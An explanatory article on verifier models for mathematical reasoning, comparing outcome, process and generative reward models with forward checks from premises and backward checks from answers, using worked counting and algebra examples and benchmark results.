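# Verifier models that check reasoning forward from the premises and backward from the conclusion

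## What a verifier has to decide

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether another model's worked solution to a problem is correct. Much of the research on verifiers concerns mathematics, where final answers are easy to grade and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. When given a mathematical problem, a language model usually writes out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before it states an answer. The verifier reads the problem and the reasoning and returns a score or a verdict. Some recent verifiers check the reasoning in two directions. They work forward from the premises of the problem, testing whether each step follows, and backward from the final answer, testing whether the conditions of the problem support it. Here, the solver is the model that writes the solution, and a candidate is one solution, including its reasoning and final answer,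 for the verifier to judge.

One job of a verifier is to choose among candidate solutions. In best-of-N selection, the solver writes N candidates for the same problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. The usual baseline is majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, used best-of-N selection with 100 candidates per problem. When Cobbe and colleagues varied that number, accuracy rose until about 400 candidates and then fell. They suggest that a large enough search turns up bad solutions that the verifier scores highly.

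The other job is revision. The verifier sends its objections back to the solver, which rewrites its solution, and the loop repeats until the verifier has no more objections or the budget runs out. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes such a loop for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The verifier writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification, and the solver works through it. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times out of five, because a verifier that misses an error on one reading may catch it on the next.

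To select among candidates, a verifier only has to rank the best one first, and it doesn't matter whether that candidate scores 0.9 or 0.3. Revision is more demanding because the verifier has to judge a single candidate with nothing to compare it to, and the solver can do very little with a verdict of "wrong" alone.

### A solution with one wrong number

The following counting problem is adapted from the opening figure of *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces one of the two-direction verifiers. How many ways are there to choose three distinct integers from 1 to 100 so that their sum is divisible by 3?

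We can sort the integers by their remainder on division by 3. There are 33 with remainder 0, 34 with remainder 1 (1, 4, 7, ..., 100) and 33 with remainder 2. Three integers have a sum divisible by 3 exactly when their remainders are all equal or all different. That leaves four cases to count, where C(n,3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n.

| Remainders | Formula | Correct value | Candidate's value |
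|---|---|---|---|
| all 0 | C(33,3) | 5,456 | 5,456 |
| all 1 | C(34,3) | 5,984 | 5,884 |
| all 2 | C(33,3) | 5,456 | 5,456 |
| one of each | 33 × 34 × 33 | 37,026 | 37,026 |
| Total | | 53,922 | 53,822 |

The candidate has the right plan and the right four cases, and it adds up its numbers correctly, but one digit is wrong. A rough sanity check won't expose the error, because the wrong and right totals are both close to the estimate. About a third of the 161,700 triples, or 53,900, should qualify, and the two totals differ from that by 78 and 22 respectively.

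### One score for the whole solution

An outcome reward model takes in the problem and a complete candidate and gives out one number, with no written reasoning. In the original version the number is the estimated probability that the candidate is correct. To train theirs, Cobbe and colleagues had the solver write 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect purely by its final answer, and taught the verifier to predict the label. (They called it simply a verifier. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, dates the term "outcome reward model" to 2022.)

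This arrangement doesn't require the model to calculate C(34,3). The model has learned what correct solutions tend to look like, and the candidate above looks like one except for one digit. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their own verifiers, which worked well even when they were much smaller than the solver, may have relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, less 20% for taking both. The solution includes the cost of only one service, but a single-score model rates it 0.999.

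Other models go by the same name but learn from human preferences. They train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response people preferred, and learn scores whose difference predicts that preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't determine what score a correct solution should get. The model can rank candidates, but it has no built-in threshold for rejecting one. Lambert reserves the name "outcome reward model" for models trained on single solutions labeled correct or incorrect. By that standard, even a model trained on pairs of one right and one wrong solution is a preference model.

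The distinction affects how to read AgentV-RL's results. Zhang, Fu and colleagues say that the five "outcome" models in their comparison score solutions "under preference supervision", so beating them is not the same as beating a verifier of the 2021 kind.

### A score for every step

A process reward model takes the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and outputs the probability that the next step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ) for each step t of a response x to a question q, and writes an outcome model, which scores the whole response, as p = ORM(q, x).

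The training labels are the expensive part. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained their process model on each solution only as far as its first incorrect step. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. In best-of-N selection, the process model beat both their outcome model and the majority vote by a margin that grew with N, although the process and outcome models were trained on quite different datasets.

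A step score narrows the search to the line that contains 5,884. The model must still recognise that the number is wrong, but it produces all its step scores in one pass over the solution and can't work through the multiplication. In an invented example, it gives the bad line 0.90 and the other five lines 0.98 each, for a product of 0.81. A flawless six-line candidate with two awkwardly worded lines at 0.93 and four lines at 0.98 has a product of 0.80, so it ranks below the flawed solution.

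### A written review

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The version in *Generative Verifiers* is given the problem, a candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" It writes a step-by-step review, then uses the probability of the word "Yes" as its score. It can also write 32 reviews of the same candidate and average their scores. To make training data, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had a language model write reviews with the help of a reference solution, and kept those whose verdict was correct.

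On the streaming problem, this verifier scored the wrong solution 0.0015, while the single-score model had scored it 0.999. A second example in the same paper is closer to the C(34,3) case, since the mistake is a slip in simplifying the equation of a line. The single-score model scored that solution 0.827, and the generative verifier scored it 0.438, which is correctly below one half, but only slightly.

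In the AgentV-RL figure, the written review misses an arithmetic error. Under "Calculation Review", it lists C(33,3)=5456 and C(34,3)=5884, copying the second value from the solution instead of checking it, and then marks the solution correct. Zhang, Fu and colleagues chose this case to promote their own system, which runs the calculation as code and gets the correct value, 5984, so the figure shows that this failure happens but not how often.

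*C2-Faith* (2026) looks at what such failures have in common. It tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a judge of solutions with altered steps. The judge used phrases like "does not follow" when it caught a change and assurances such as "a valid next step" when it missed one. The steps it wrongly accepted contained many procedural words like "let" and "substitute", while those it caught more often contained concrete mathematical objects. If that pattern holds, a bare numerical claim like C(34,3)=5884 should be one of the easier errors to catch. A written review therefore has a fair chance of catching it, but could still miss it because nothing forces the review to redo the calculation.

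### Wrong answers, and right answers for bad reasons

If a verifier accepts the total of 53,822, that is a false positive in the ordinary sense, because the answer is wrong. Suppose the solver makes a second mistake and writes 37,126 for the mixed case. The two mistakes cancel and the total is 53,922, which is right. A verifier that accepts this solution has also produced a false positive, but only the reasoning is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues used "false positives" in this narrower sense in 2021, for the flawed solutions that their labels counted as correct.

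Cancelling slips are far from the only route. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions from one small model into six types:

- The method is nonsense and the numbers happen to cooperate, as when a solver "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s.
- The error can't reach the answer: the solver finds x = −5 where the truth is 5, but the question asks for |x|.
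- The solver checks a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for all n.
- It divides by x without asking whether x could be zero.
- It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the case that matters turns out to be equilateral.
- In a "miracle step", the correct expression simply appears after some confused working, with nothing to connect the two.

Many miracle steps may occur because the model has memorized the answer. When Mang and colleagues had the model answer without showing any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports similar jumps, including a solution that assumes three values of an unknown function without explanation and reaches the right answer.

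Accepting lucky solutions, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, harms training even if it doesn't harm the user. Lightman and colleagues trained small outcome models on the same solutions with two sets of labels, one from checking final answers and one from their large process model. The models trained on the process model's labels were noticeably better at selecting solutions. The researchers attribute this to more accurate labels for lucky solutions. Final-answer grading also hides the problem in most best-of-N results, because choosing a lucky solution counts as a success.

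### How one mistake spreads

Error propagation can mean that an early mistake in a solution affects later steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes native errors, which are steps that are wrong in themselves, from accumulation errors, which are steps that are valid in themselves but rest on an earlier wrong one. In the counting problem, 5,884 is the native error and 53,822 is the accumulation error. The final addition is correct, so a verifier that checks only the addition will accept it.

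The verifier can also copy the solution's mistake into its own reasoning, as the review does with 5,884. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured something similar by asking models to judge answers with and without the solver's reasoning. On a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers when given only the answers, and about 86% when also given the reasoning (the paper's table gives shares of all answers; these are recalculated as shares of the wrong ones). Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, accepted 29% without the reasoning and 8% with it, apparently because it found the errors in the reasoning.

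In mathematics the strong model's advantage is harder to see. The sample of grade-school problems contained only 30 wrong answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 12 of them without the reasoning and 26 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 9 without it and 11 with it. Thirty cases are too few to settle much, but they give no sign that seeing the reasoning helps a judge reject wrong answers. Tu and colleagues think weak judges are misled because a chain of reasoning can stay coherent after an early error, and the wrong total above fits that description.

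In these figures, Qwen3-8B verified its own solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that verification tends to help more when the solver and verifier come from different model families. Using a different model as the verifier, or taking a different route through the problem, can give the check some independence from the solution.

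A verifier can therefore check a solution in two directions. A forward check tests the line with C(34,3) against the problem and the steps already verified, and should find the error there. A backward check starts from 53,822 and tests whether it is the number of qualifying triples, for instance by having a program count them, without relying on 5,884. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in each check. An answer can pass the backward check even though the reasoning is bad, as it would in the version where the slips cancel. A forward check of a long solution can itself make mistakes and overlook a condition in the problem. Together, the two checks are meant to determine whether the answer follows from the problem by valid steps and whether it is still correct when checked independently of those steps.

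## Checking forward from the premises

A forward check goes through the solution in the order the solver wrote it. The verifier splits the solution into claims small enough to test and lists the tests it will run. It then checks, one claim at a time, whether each follows from the problem and the claims that have already passed. It can stop and give its verdict at the first claim that fails.

In the counting problem, the claims about remainders pass, and so does C(33,3) = 5,456. The next claim, C(34,3) = 5,884, fails, so the verifier can reject the solution without reading the total.

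Stopping at the failed claim doesn't change the verdict. Any later claim that depends on it is unsupported, and the others can't make it true. The verdict is about the reasoning, so the version with two errors that cancel out fails at the same line even though its total is right.

### Plan, validate, verdict

The forward agent in AgentV-RL follows this procedure using three prompts, which one language model works through in order. In the planning stage, the model reads the problem and the solution, breaks both into parts and writes a list of checks. The prompt includes an instruction not to "verify, compute, or decide correctness" yet, so each entry describes only what to check later. A likely benefit is that the model has to choose its checks before judging the solution.

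In the validation stage, the model works through the list one check at a time, using several turns for a check if needed. It restates the check, reasons about it and can run a calculation in Python. It may end the stage when it has finished every check, or earlier if it finds "a clear error", though it doesn't have to stop there.

In the verdict stage, the model reviews its own checks and answers true only if all of them passed. It can also answer false because of an inconsistency that it notices only now. A bare true or false can't rank candidates, so Zhang, Fu and colleagues use the probability of the word "True" as a confidence score:

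ℓ(x, y) = π(True | x, y, f, I)

Here π is the verifier, x is the problem, y is the candidate, f is the review the verifier has just written, and I is the question of whether the solving process is correct. *Generative Verifiers* used the same formula with the word "Yes". The difference is that f now records a series of planned checks.

On average, the forward agent writes 4,114 tokens (word pieces) per review over 5.7 rounds, while the base model writes 2,560 in one round. The forward agent's review also takes about a third longer, 159 seconds compared with 119 on the same hardware.

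### When a claim follows

The ideal test is logical entailment. Write q for the problem, c₁, …, cₙ for the claims in order, and Vᵢ₋₁ for the set of claims before cᵢ that have passed. Claim cᵢ passes if

q, Vᵢ₋₁ ⊨ cᵢ

where ⊨ means that cᵢ can't be false while everything on the left is true. If every claim passes, the final answer must be true whenever the statements of the problem are true.

The left side should hold only verified claims. If it held everything the solver had written so far, it would include 5,884, and the total of 53,822 would follow because the four values add up to it. Without 5,884, the total has no support. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example built from coded rules. The solver invents a rule that leads from AZ to SG, then applies a genuine rule that leads from SG to C6. A judge that tested the second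 step against all the earlier claims scored it 1.00, while the paper's method, which drops the failed claim first, scored it 0.00.

Current verifiers of this kind use a language model to estimate whether a claim follows, rather than computing ⊨, and the model can accept steps that aren't fully justified. In a case from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solver concluded "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently by filling in the rule themselves. That rule was in the problem, but judges that fill in missing rules would also accept a step that needs a rule the problem doesn't contain.

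The instructions can also require only consistency, which is weaker than entailment. AgentV-RL's validation prompt has the model check whether a step is "logically consistent with all previously verified steps". If a solution has established that n is even, the claim that n is divisible by 4 is consistent with that but doesn't follow from it.

*LogicTrack* (2026) translates each step into formal logic, tests the translation with a logic solver, and backtracks at the first step that fails. The solver's test is exact, but the translation may not match the original step's meaning.

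### An equation with ten roots

Zhang, Fu and colleagues publish a condensed record of the forward agent at work on this equation:

x¹⁰ + (13x − 1)¹⁰ = 0

It has ten complex roots, which form five pairs r and r̄, where r̄ is r with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. The problem is to find the sum of 1/(r r̄) over the five pairs, and the candidate's answer is 0. Its first claim is that if r is a root, then 1/(13r) is also a root, which it uses to pair up the roots and rewrite the sum. Its next claim is that the roots add up to 0 by Vieta's formulas, which give the sum of a polynomial's roots from its coefficients. The last step is to conclude from this that the squares of the roots also add up to 0, and that the whole expression is therefore 0.

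The agent plans four checks: the pairing, the rewriting that depends on it, the sum of the roots, and the final step to zero. For the first, it substitutes s = 1/(13r) into the left side of the equation and gets

s¹⁰ + (13s − 1)¹⁰ = [1 + 13¹⁰(1 − r)¹⁰] / (13¹⁰r¹⁰)

This equals 0 only if (1 − r)¹⁰ = −1/13¹⁰, and the original equation doesn't imply that. The claim fails.

The agent has shown only that the pairing doesn't follow, which is enough to reject it. The pairing is also false. Every root r satisfies |13r − 1| = |r|, so |r| lies between 1/14 and 1/12. Then |1/(13r)| lies between 12/13 and 14/13, so 1/(13r) is far too large to be a root.

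The agent could have stopped here, but it found a second, independent error. The coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1 + 13¹⁰ and the coefficient of x⁹ is −10·13⁹, so the roots add up to 10·13⁹/(1 + 13¹⁰), or about 0.77. The agent's verdict of "false" is correct. The right answer is 850. Dividing the equation by x¹⁰ gives 1/r = 13 − ω, where ω is one of the ten numbers whose tenth power is −1. Each pair contributes 170 − 13(ω + ω̄), and the ten values of ω add up to 0, so the five pairs add up to 5 × 170.

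Between these two findings, the agent made an algebra mistake in its second check. The candidate had correctly written the reciprocal of 1/(13r) × 1/(13r̄) as 13²r r̄, but the agent wrote it as 13²/(r r̄) and called the algebra valid. This didn't change the verdict, because the pairing had already failed. By continuing after that failure, the agent gave the solver a second real error to fix, but it also put a false line into the review.

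### Keeping an early mistake out of later judgments

Showing the verifier less of the solution can protect its later judgments. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* has a model name the earlier steps that each step needs. In the counting problem, the final addition needs the four case values but not the argument about remainders. The model checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only the named premises. A program then follows the links between steps and marks every valid step that depends on a wrong one as an accumulation error. Every step gets a label, including those after the first failure.

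The gains were largest for accumulation errors. In wrong solutions to grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of these errors when it read everything up to the current step, and 58% when it used premise links. GPT-4o improved from 13% to 45%. Some of that improvement comes from the program, which assigns the label by rule, while the baseline model had to work it out. The gains were smaller for steps that were wrong in themselves, from 61% to 75% for Llama and from 48% to 55% for GPT-4o.

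Premise links also cause false alarms, especially in small models. On correct solutions to harder competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 91% of steps correctly with the full context and 51% with premise links. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%. The small model missed more of the necessary premises, and a valid step looks unsupported when one of its premises is missing.

When a verifier is unsure of a claim, keeping or dropping it outright ignores that uncertainty. ARES, a method from You et al., instead runs the same forward check many times. In each run, a language model estimates the probability that the claims kept so far entail the next one, and the program keeps the new claim with that probability. A claim's score is its average estimate over all the runs.

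Suppose the model gives C(34,3) = 5,884 a probability of 0.6. About 60% of the copies keep this line, and in those copies the total of 53,822 almost certainly follows. In the others, the total has no support and scores close to 0. The total's average score is therefore about 0.6, so doubt about one line also lowers the score of the line that depends on it.

ARES guarantees that, for m derived claims and N ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) copies, every score is within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten claims need 265 copies if ε and δ are both 0.1. The exact value is the score that the same language model would produce if the program averaged over every combination of kept and dropped claims. The guarantee therefore limits sampling error but doesn't correct the model's mistakes in judging entailment.

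ARES's advantage over other methods depends heavily on the kind of chain. You and colleagues built artificial chains of coded rules and removed one rule from each to create an error that would spread. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES reached a macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed errors against false alarms) of 0.90 on these chains, and the best alternative reached 0.63. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions, ARES scored 0.640, while a judge that read the whole chain at once scored 0.643. On DeltaBench, which has long reasoning chains, ARES scored 0.708, against 0.699 for testing each claim against all earlier claims, sound or not. You and colleagues attribute the smaller differences on these benchmarks to errors spreading less in naturally occurring chains and to annotators not always marking them when they do.

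All of these methods judge a step before they have seen what comes of it. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, drop that restriction. Their method, Veracity Search, looks for the best set of true/false labels for all the steps together. It scores a set of labels v by

R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z)

which is the probability that a language model, having read the problem x and the reasoning z, produces those labels followed by the correct answer y*. With N steps there are 2ᴺ possible sets, too many to try. The search starts from a greedy guess and flips one random label at a time. It keeps any flip that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. An early label can therefore change in the light of later steps.

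Kim and colleagues compared this method with a model that labels the steps in order while seeing its own earlier labels, which is close to a plain forward check. With Qwen3-8B, the in-order model labeled 67% of steps correctly on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, and 62% on grade-school mathematics. The search raised these figures to 95% and 75%, but it needs the correct answer, which a verifier normally doesn't have. The errors were also mostly artificial. In the mathematics problems, the researchers changed numbers until half of the steps were wrong, without carrying the changes forward, whereas a solver's own mistake usually spreads to the lines that use it. In one example, a farmer's ducks lay 17 eggs instead of 16 and the next two subtractions are wrong, but the following line gives the correct remainder of 9.

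Kim and colleagues trained a model on labels from the search so that it wouldn't need the answer. In slides for the 2026 conference version, they report using the model to repair corrupted ProntoQA chains. On the longest puzzles, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 52% of the time from the corrupted chain and 81% of the time after the repair. ProntoQA makes repair easy, because inserting or removing "not" corrects a false statement. When the error is a wrong number, such as 5,884 instead of 5,984, flagging it doesn't supply the right one.

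*SAFE* (2026) intervenes earlier, while the solver is still writing. It is designed for questions that require combining facts from several passages. A verifier checks each new step against the passages, and if the step fails, the solver revises it before continuing, so later steps build on the corrected version.

### When the first rejection is in the wrong place

If the entailment test is perfect, the first claim to fail is the first error. A lenient judge may accept the incorrect 5,884 and first reject 53,822, even though the addition there is correct. A solver that receives this objection will look for the mistake in the wrong line.

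Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, supplement the forward check by testing whether each step can support the next one. If a step passes the forward check but fails this second test, their method, PRO, splits that step and the next one into smaller units and checks them again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency before identifying the source.

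They tested PRO on 400 solutions to grade-school problems in which people had marked the step with the first error. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions for which each method correctly identified that step.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 45.9 | 65.7 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Premise links | 58.0 | 68.6 | 77.8 | 63.8 |
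| Forward check only | 68.1 | 71.0 | 79.7 | 68.6 |
| PRO | 68.1 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 70.5 |

Forward checking helped the smallest model by 22 points and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 or Llama. However, DeepSeek accepted 95% of the correct solutions with the forward check, compared with 79% when it read them whole. The whole-solution figures come from a public leaderboard, so the comparison with that row is looser than the others. PRO's lead over the plain forward check ranged from zero to six points. It was larger on long chains of additions, where the forward check's score fell from 99 on the shortest problems to 47 on the longest, and PRO's fell from 98 to 57.

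### What a forward check misses

A forward check tests only the steps that a candidate solution contains. Suppose a candidate for the counting problem includes triples with repeated integers, although the question asks for distinct ones. Its arithmetic may be correct, and only a comparison with the question exposes the mistake. This is one reason Zou and colleagues also require a candidate to pass a backward check. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar gap with an equation whose solutions are 0 and 2. A candidate that gives only 2 passes, because the check confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't look for others. Yin points out that formal proof checking can leave the same gap. If a language model writes the statements, the proof checker tests only those statements and not the cases the model left out.

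Missing steps are also hard to notice. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked judges whether the answer still followed. Three judges accepted 78%, 92% and 95% of these solutions, and the largest judge accepted the most. This is often defensible, because a reader can infer the missing step from the rest. But the largest judge flagged only 5% of these solutions, compared with 29% of solutions that contained an invented fact.

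A verifier can overlook missing steps even when asked specifically about completeness. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared such a verifier with GPT-5.4 and inspected their 17 disagreements by hand. In 10 of them, the verifier had accepted a solution that left out an important step.

The result also depends on how the verifier splits the solution into claims. ARES takes the split as given and can't find an error inside a single claim. AgentV-RL leaves the split to the model that writes the plan, and the ten-root example shows how that can go wrong. The candidate says that the roots add up to 0 and that their squares therefore do too. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since 1 and −1 add up to 0 but their squares add up to 2. The agent tested the sum of the roots but not the inference to the squares. If the roots had added up to 0, the bad inference might have passed. The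 agent also planned a check on a fraction with a zero denominator. No such fraction appears in the candidate as printed, though the condensed record may have left that line out.

Forward checks may struggle most with solutions that are coherent throughout but start from a false conjecture. Suppose a solver places points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the regions inside, with no three lines crossing at one point. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The solver concludes that the number doubles each time and answers 32 for six points, but the correct count is 31. An entailment test would reject the conjecture, because five cases don't establish a rule. A model that checks for consistency with the verified steps could easily accept it, because it fits all five cases, and the answer then follows validly from it.

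## Checking backward from the answer

Researchers use the term "backward check" for at least four procedures that start from the final answer. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The right answer is 21, and a tempting wrong answer is 23, the middle number.

| Procedure | What the verifier does with the answer 23 |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Adds 23 + 25 + 27, gets 75 instead of 69, and rejects the answer |
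| Dependency tracing | Finds the equation that produced 23 and asks whether it follows from the problem |
| Recovering a hidden number | Hides the 69, asks a model what the sum must be if the answer is 23, and compares the reply with 69 |
| Inverse scoring | Estimates how probable the solver's written reasoning is, given the problem and the answer 23 |

Substitution and recovery use the same addition here, but recovery hides the 69 from the model, so the model can't adjust the calculation to match it. Some process reward models read a solution's steps in reverse order, which is different from all four.

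### Substituting the answer

A verifier can check an answer by substituting it into each condition of the problem and testing whether the condition holds. It doesn't need the reasoning that led to the answer, so mistakes in that reasoning can't carry over into the check.

A solver given the equation √(x + 3) = x − 3 may square both sides to get x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, simplify this to (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, and answer "1 and 6". Substituting 6 into the original equation makes both sides equal 3, but substituting 1 makes the left side 2 and the right side −2, so 1 is not a solution.

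A forward check could easily miss this, because all the algebra is valid. Any number that solves the original equation also solves the squared one. The algebra proves that a solution must be 1 or 6, and the solver's only mistake is to conclude that both work.

Substituting an answer back into the equation doesn't show whether the solver missed other solutions. For example, a solver might divide both sides of x² = 5x by x and answer x = 5. The answer passes because substitution gives 25 = 25, but x = 0 is also a solution. A strict forward check would catch the mistake, because dividing by x is invalid unless x is known to be nonzero.

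Zhang, Fu and colleagues say that AgentV-RL's forward agent checks "sufficiency" and its backward agent checks "necessity". Both labels are correct as descriptions of the problem's conditions. A valid derivation of the answer from the conditions shows that the conditions are sufficient for the answer. If the answer also implies the conditions, then they are necessary for it.

As descriptions of the answer, the terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" are reversed. Zhang, Fu and colleagues write that the backward agent verifies the "necessity of a solution", but substituting 5 into x² = 5x shows only that 5 is sufficient to satisfy the equation. It isn't necessary, since 0 works too. To show that there are no other solutions, the solver needs a valid derivation from the equation, like the one that ruled out everything except 1 and 6.

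If a problem has exactly one answer, as most school word problems do, an answer that satisfies every condition must be correct. If the problem asks for all solutions or for the largest possible value, the verifier also needs an argument that there are no other solutions or that no larger value is possible. In both cases, a correct answer still passes if it was a guess.

### Tracing what the answer depends on

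AgentV-RL's backward agent follows the same three stages as the forward agent. Both use the same validation and verdict prompts, so they differ only in their general instructions and planning prompt. The backward planning prompt instructs the model to identify the final claim and work back to the intermediate statements that must be true for it to hold. The model then lists what to check, paying attention to hidden assumptions and to whether each operation is reversible. The agent is meant to catch solutions that read well but violate a condition of the problem or omit a necessary proof. A backward review uses about as many tokens as a forward one, 4,235 on average.

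The instruction about reversibility helps with the square-root equation. Squaring loses the sign of each side, so an agent that tries to undo it should discover that 1 fails. The instruction helps less with the lost root, because multiplying x = 5 by x gives x² = 5x again. To find the missing 0, the agent has to notice that dividing by x assumes x isn't zero.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues publish one case of the backward agent at work. The problem states that

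(3t² + 5t + a)(4t² + bt − 2) = 12t⁴ + 26t³ − 8t² − 16t + 6

and asks for a + b. The t³ terms give 3b + 20 = 26, so b = 2. The constants give −2a = 6, so a = −3, and the answer is −1. The candidate correctly finds a = −3 but reports b = 11/2, for a total of 5/2. It has expanded the product incorrectly, with mistakes in the coefficients of t² and t, and it uses the incorrect t equation to find b.

In its plan, the agent traces the answer back to the values of a and b, then to the equations for them, then to the expansion. It runs the checks in the opposite order, starting with the expansion, which was the candidate's first step. It multiplies the polynomials by hand, repeats the expansion in Python, and finds the two wrong coefficients. It finally substitutes b = 11/2 into 3b + 20 and gets 36.5 instead of 26.

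That last calculation is enough to reject the candidate's answer, and the agent could have done it first. The equation 3b + 20 = 26 was already in the candidate solution, so the substitution didn't need a new expansion. Another quick test is to set t = 1 in the original identity. With the candidate's values, the left side is 5 × 7.5 = 37.5 and the right side is 20.

The agent's verdict of "false" is correct, but most of the work behind it is forward checking. That work is somewhat useful for revision because it shows the solver which coefficients are wrong, while a failed substitution shows only that there is an error somewhere. The review still misses an arithmetic mistake the candidate made when solving its incorrect t equation, which gives b = 8, not 11/2, when a = −3.

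The verifier can't substitute the final answer, 5/2, directly into the problem's conditions, because they involve a and b separately. It has to take the values of a and b from the candidate's working or solve for them again.

### Recovering a hidden number

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model check its own answers by hiding parts of the problem. The model first samples several candidate answers. For each one, it rewrites the question and answer as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam", and adds it to the problem as a known fact. The program then replaces a number in the problem with X and asks the model to find X. It does this for each number in turn and repeats the process several times. An answer's score is the number of times the model recovers the hidden number exactly:

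Score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[M(X − fᵣ + f_y) = fᵣ]

Here X is the full problem, fᵣ is the hidden condition, f_y is the statement made from answer y, and M is the model's reply on attempt p. The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula appears to swap the labels of the method's two variants. The variant shown here is the one the text describes for arithmetic.) For other kinds of problem, the model judges whether the conditions and the new statement are all correct together, and the score counts how often it answers "true".

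Hiding only one number would be risky because the answer may not depend on it. In one of the paper's examples, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earned at the weekend. The answer is $169, which can't be used to work out Friday's 9 hours.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, this method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought answers to 65.1%. When Weng and colleagues added the method to majority voting, which also uses several samples, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. The weaker code-davinci-001 gained almost nothing in either setting.

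Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, simplified the question and combined the result with the vote. Their method, FOBAR, skips the rewriting, which can introduce mistakes. It replaces a number with x and adds a fixed sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for the value of x. For each distinct answer A, it then calculates three quantities:

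- P_F(A), the share of the sampled solutions that reach A;
- P_B(A) = (Z_A + ε) / (Σ Z + ε|𝒜|), where Z_A is the number of successful recoveries using A, Σ Z is the total for all the answers, |𝒜| is the number of distinct answers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero;
- P(A) ∝ P_F(A)^α · P_B(A)^(1−α), the combined score, with α = 0.5 in the experiments.

The paper's example is the problem about three odd numbers. Of 40 sampled solutions, 24 answered 23 and 16 answered 21, so a majority vote returns 23, which is wrong. The program then hid the 69 in the problem and prompted the model for the missing number ten times with each answer. The model replied 69 every time when given 21, and 75 every time when given 23. The combined score is therefore about √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63 for 21 and almost 0 for 23.

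The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems, in percent, with the standard chain-of-thought prompt.

| Method | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 76.6 | 82.7 | 90.6 |
| Majority vote | 81.4 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Self-Verification, rerun | 75.8 | 83.2 | 90.7 |
| FOBAR's backward score only | 82.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| FOBAR, both scores | 83.5 | 86.6 | 91.4 |

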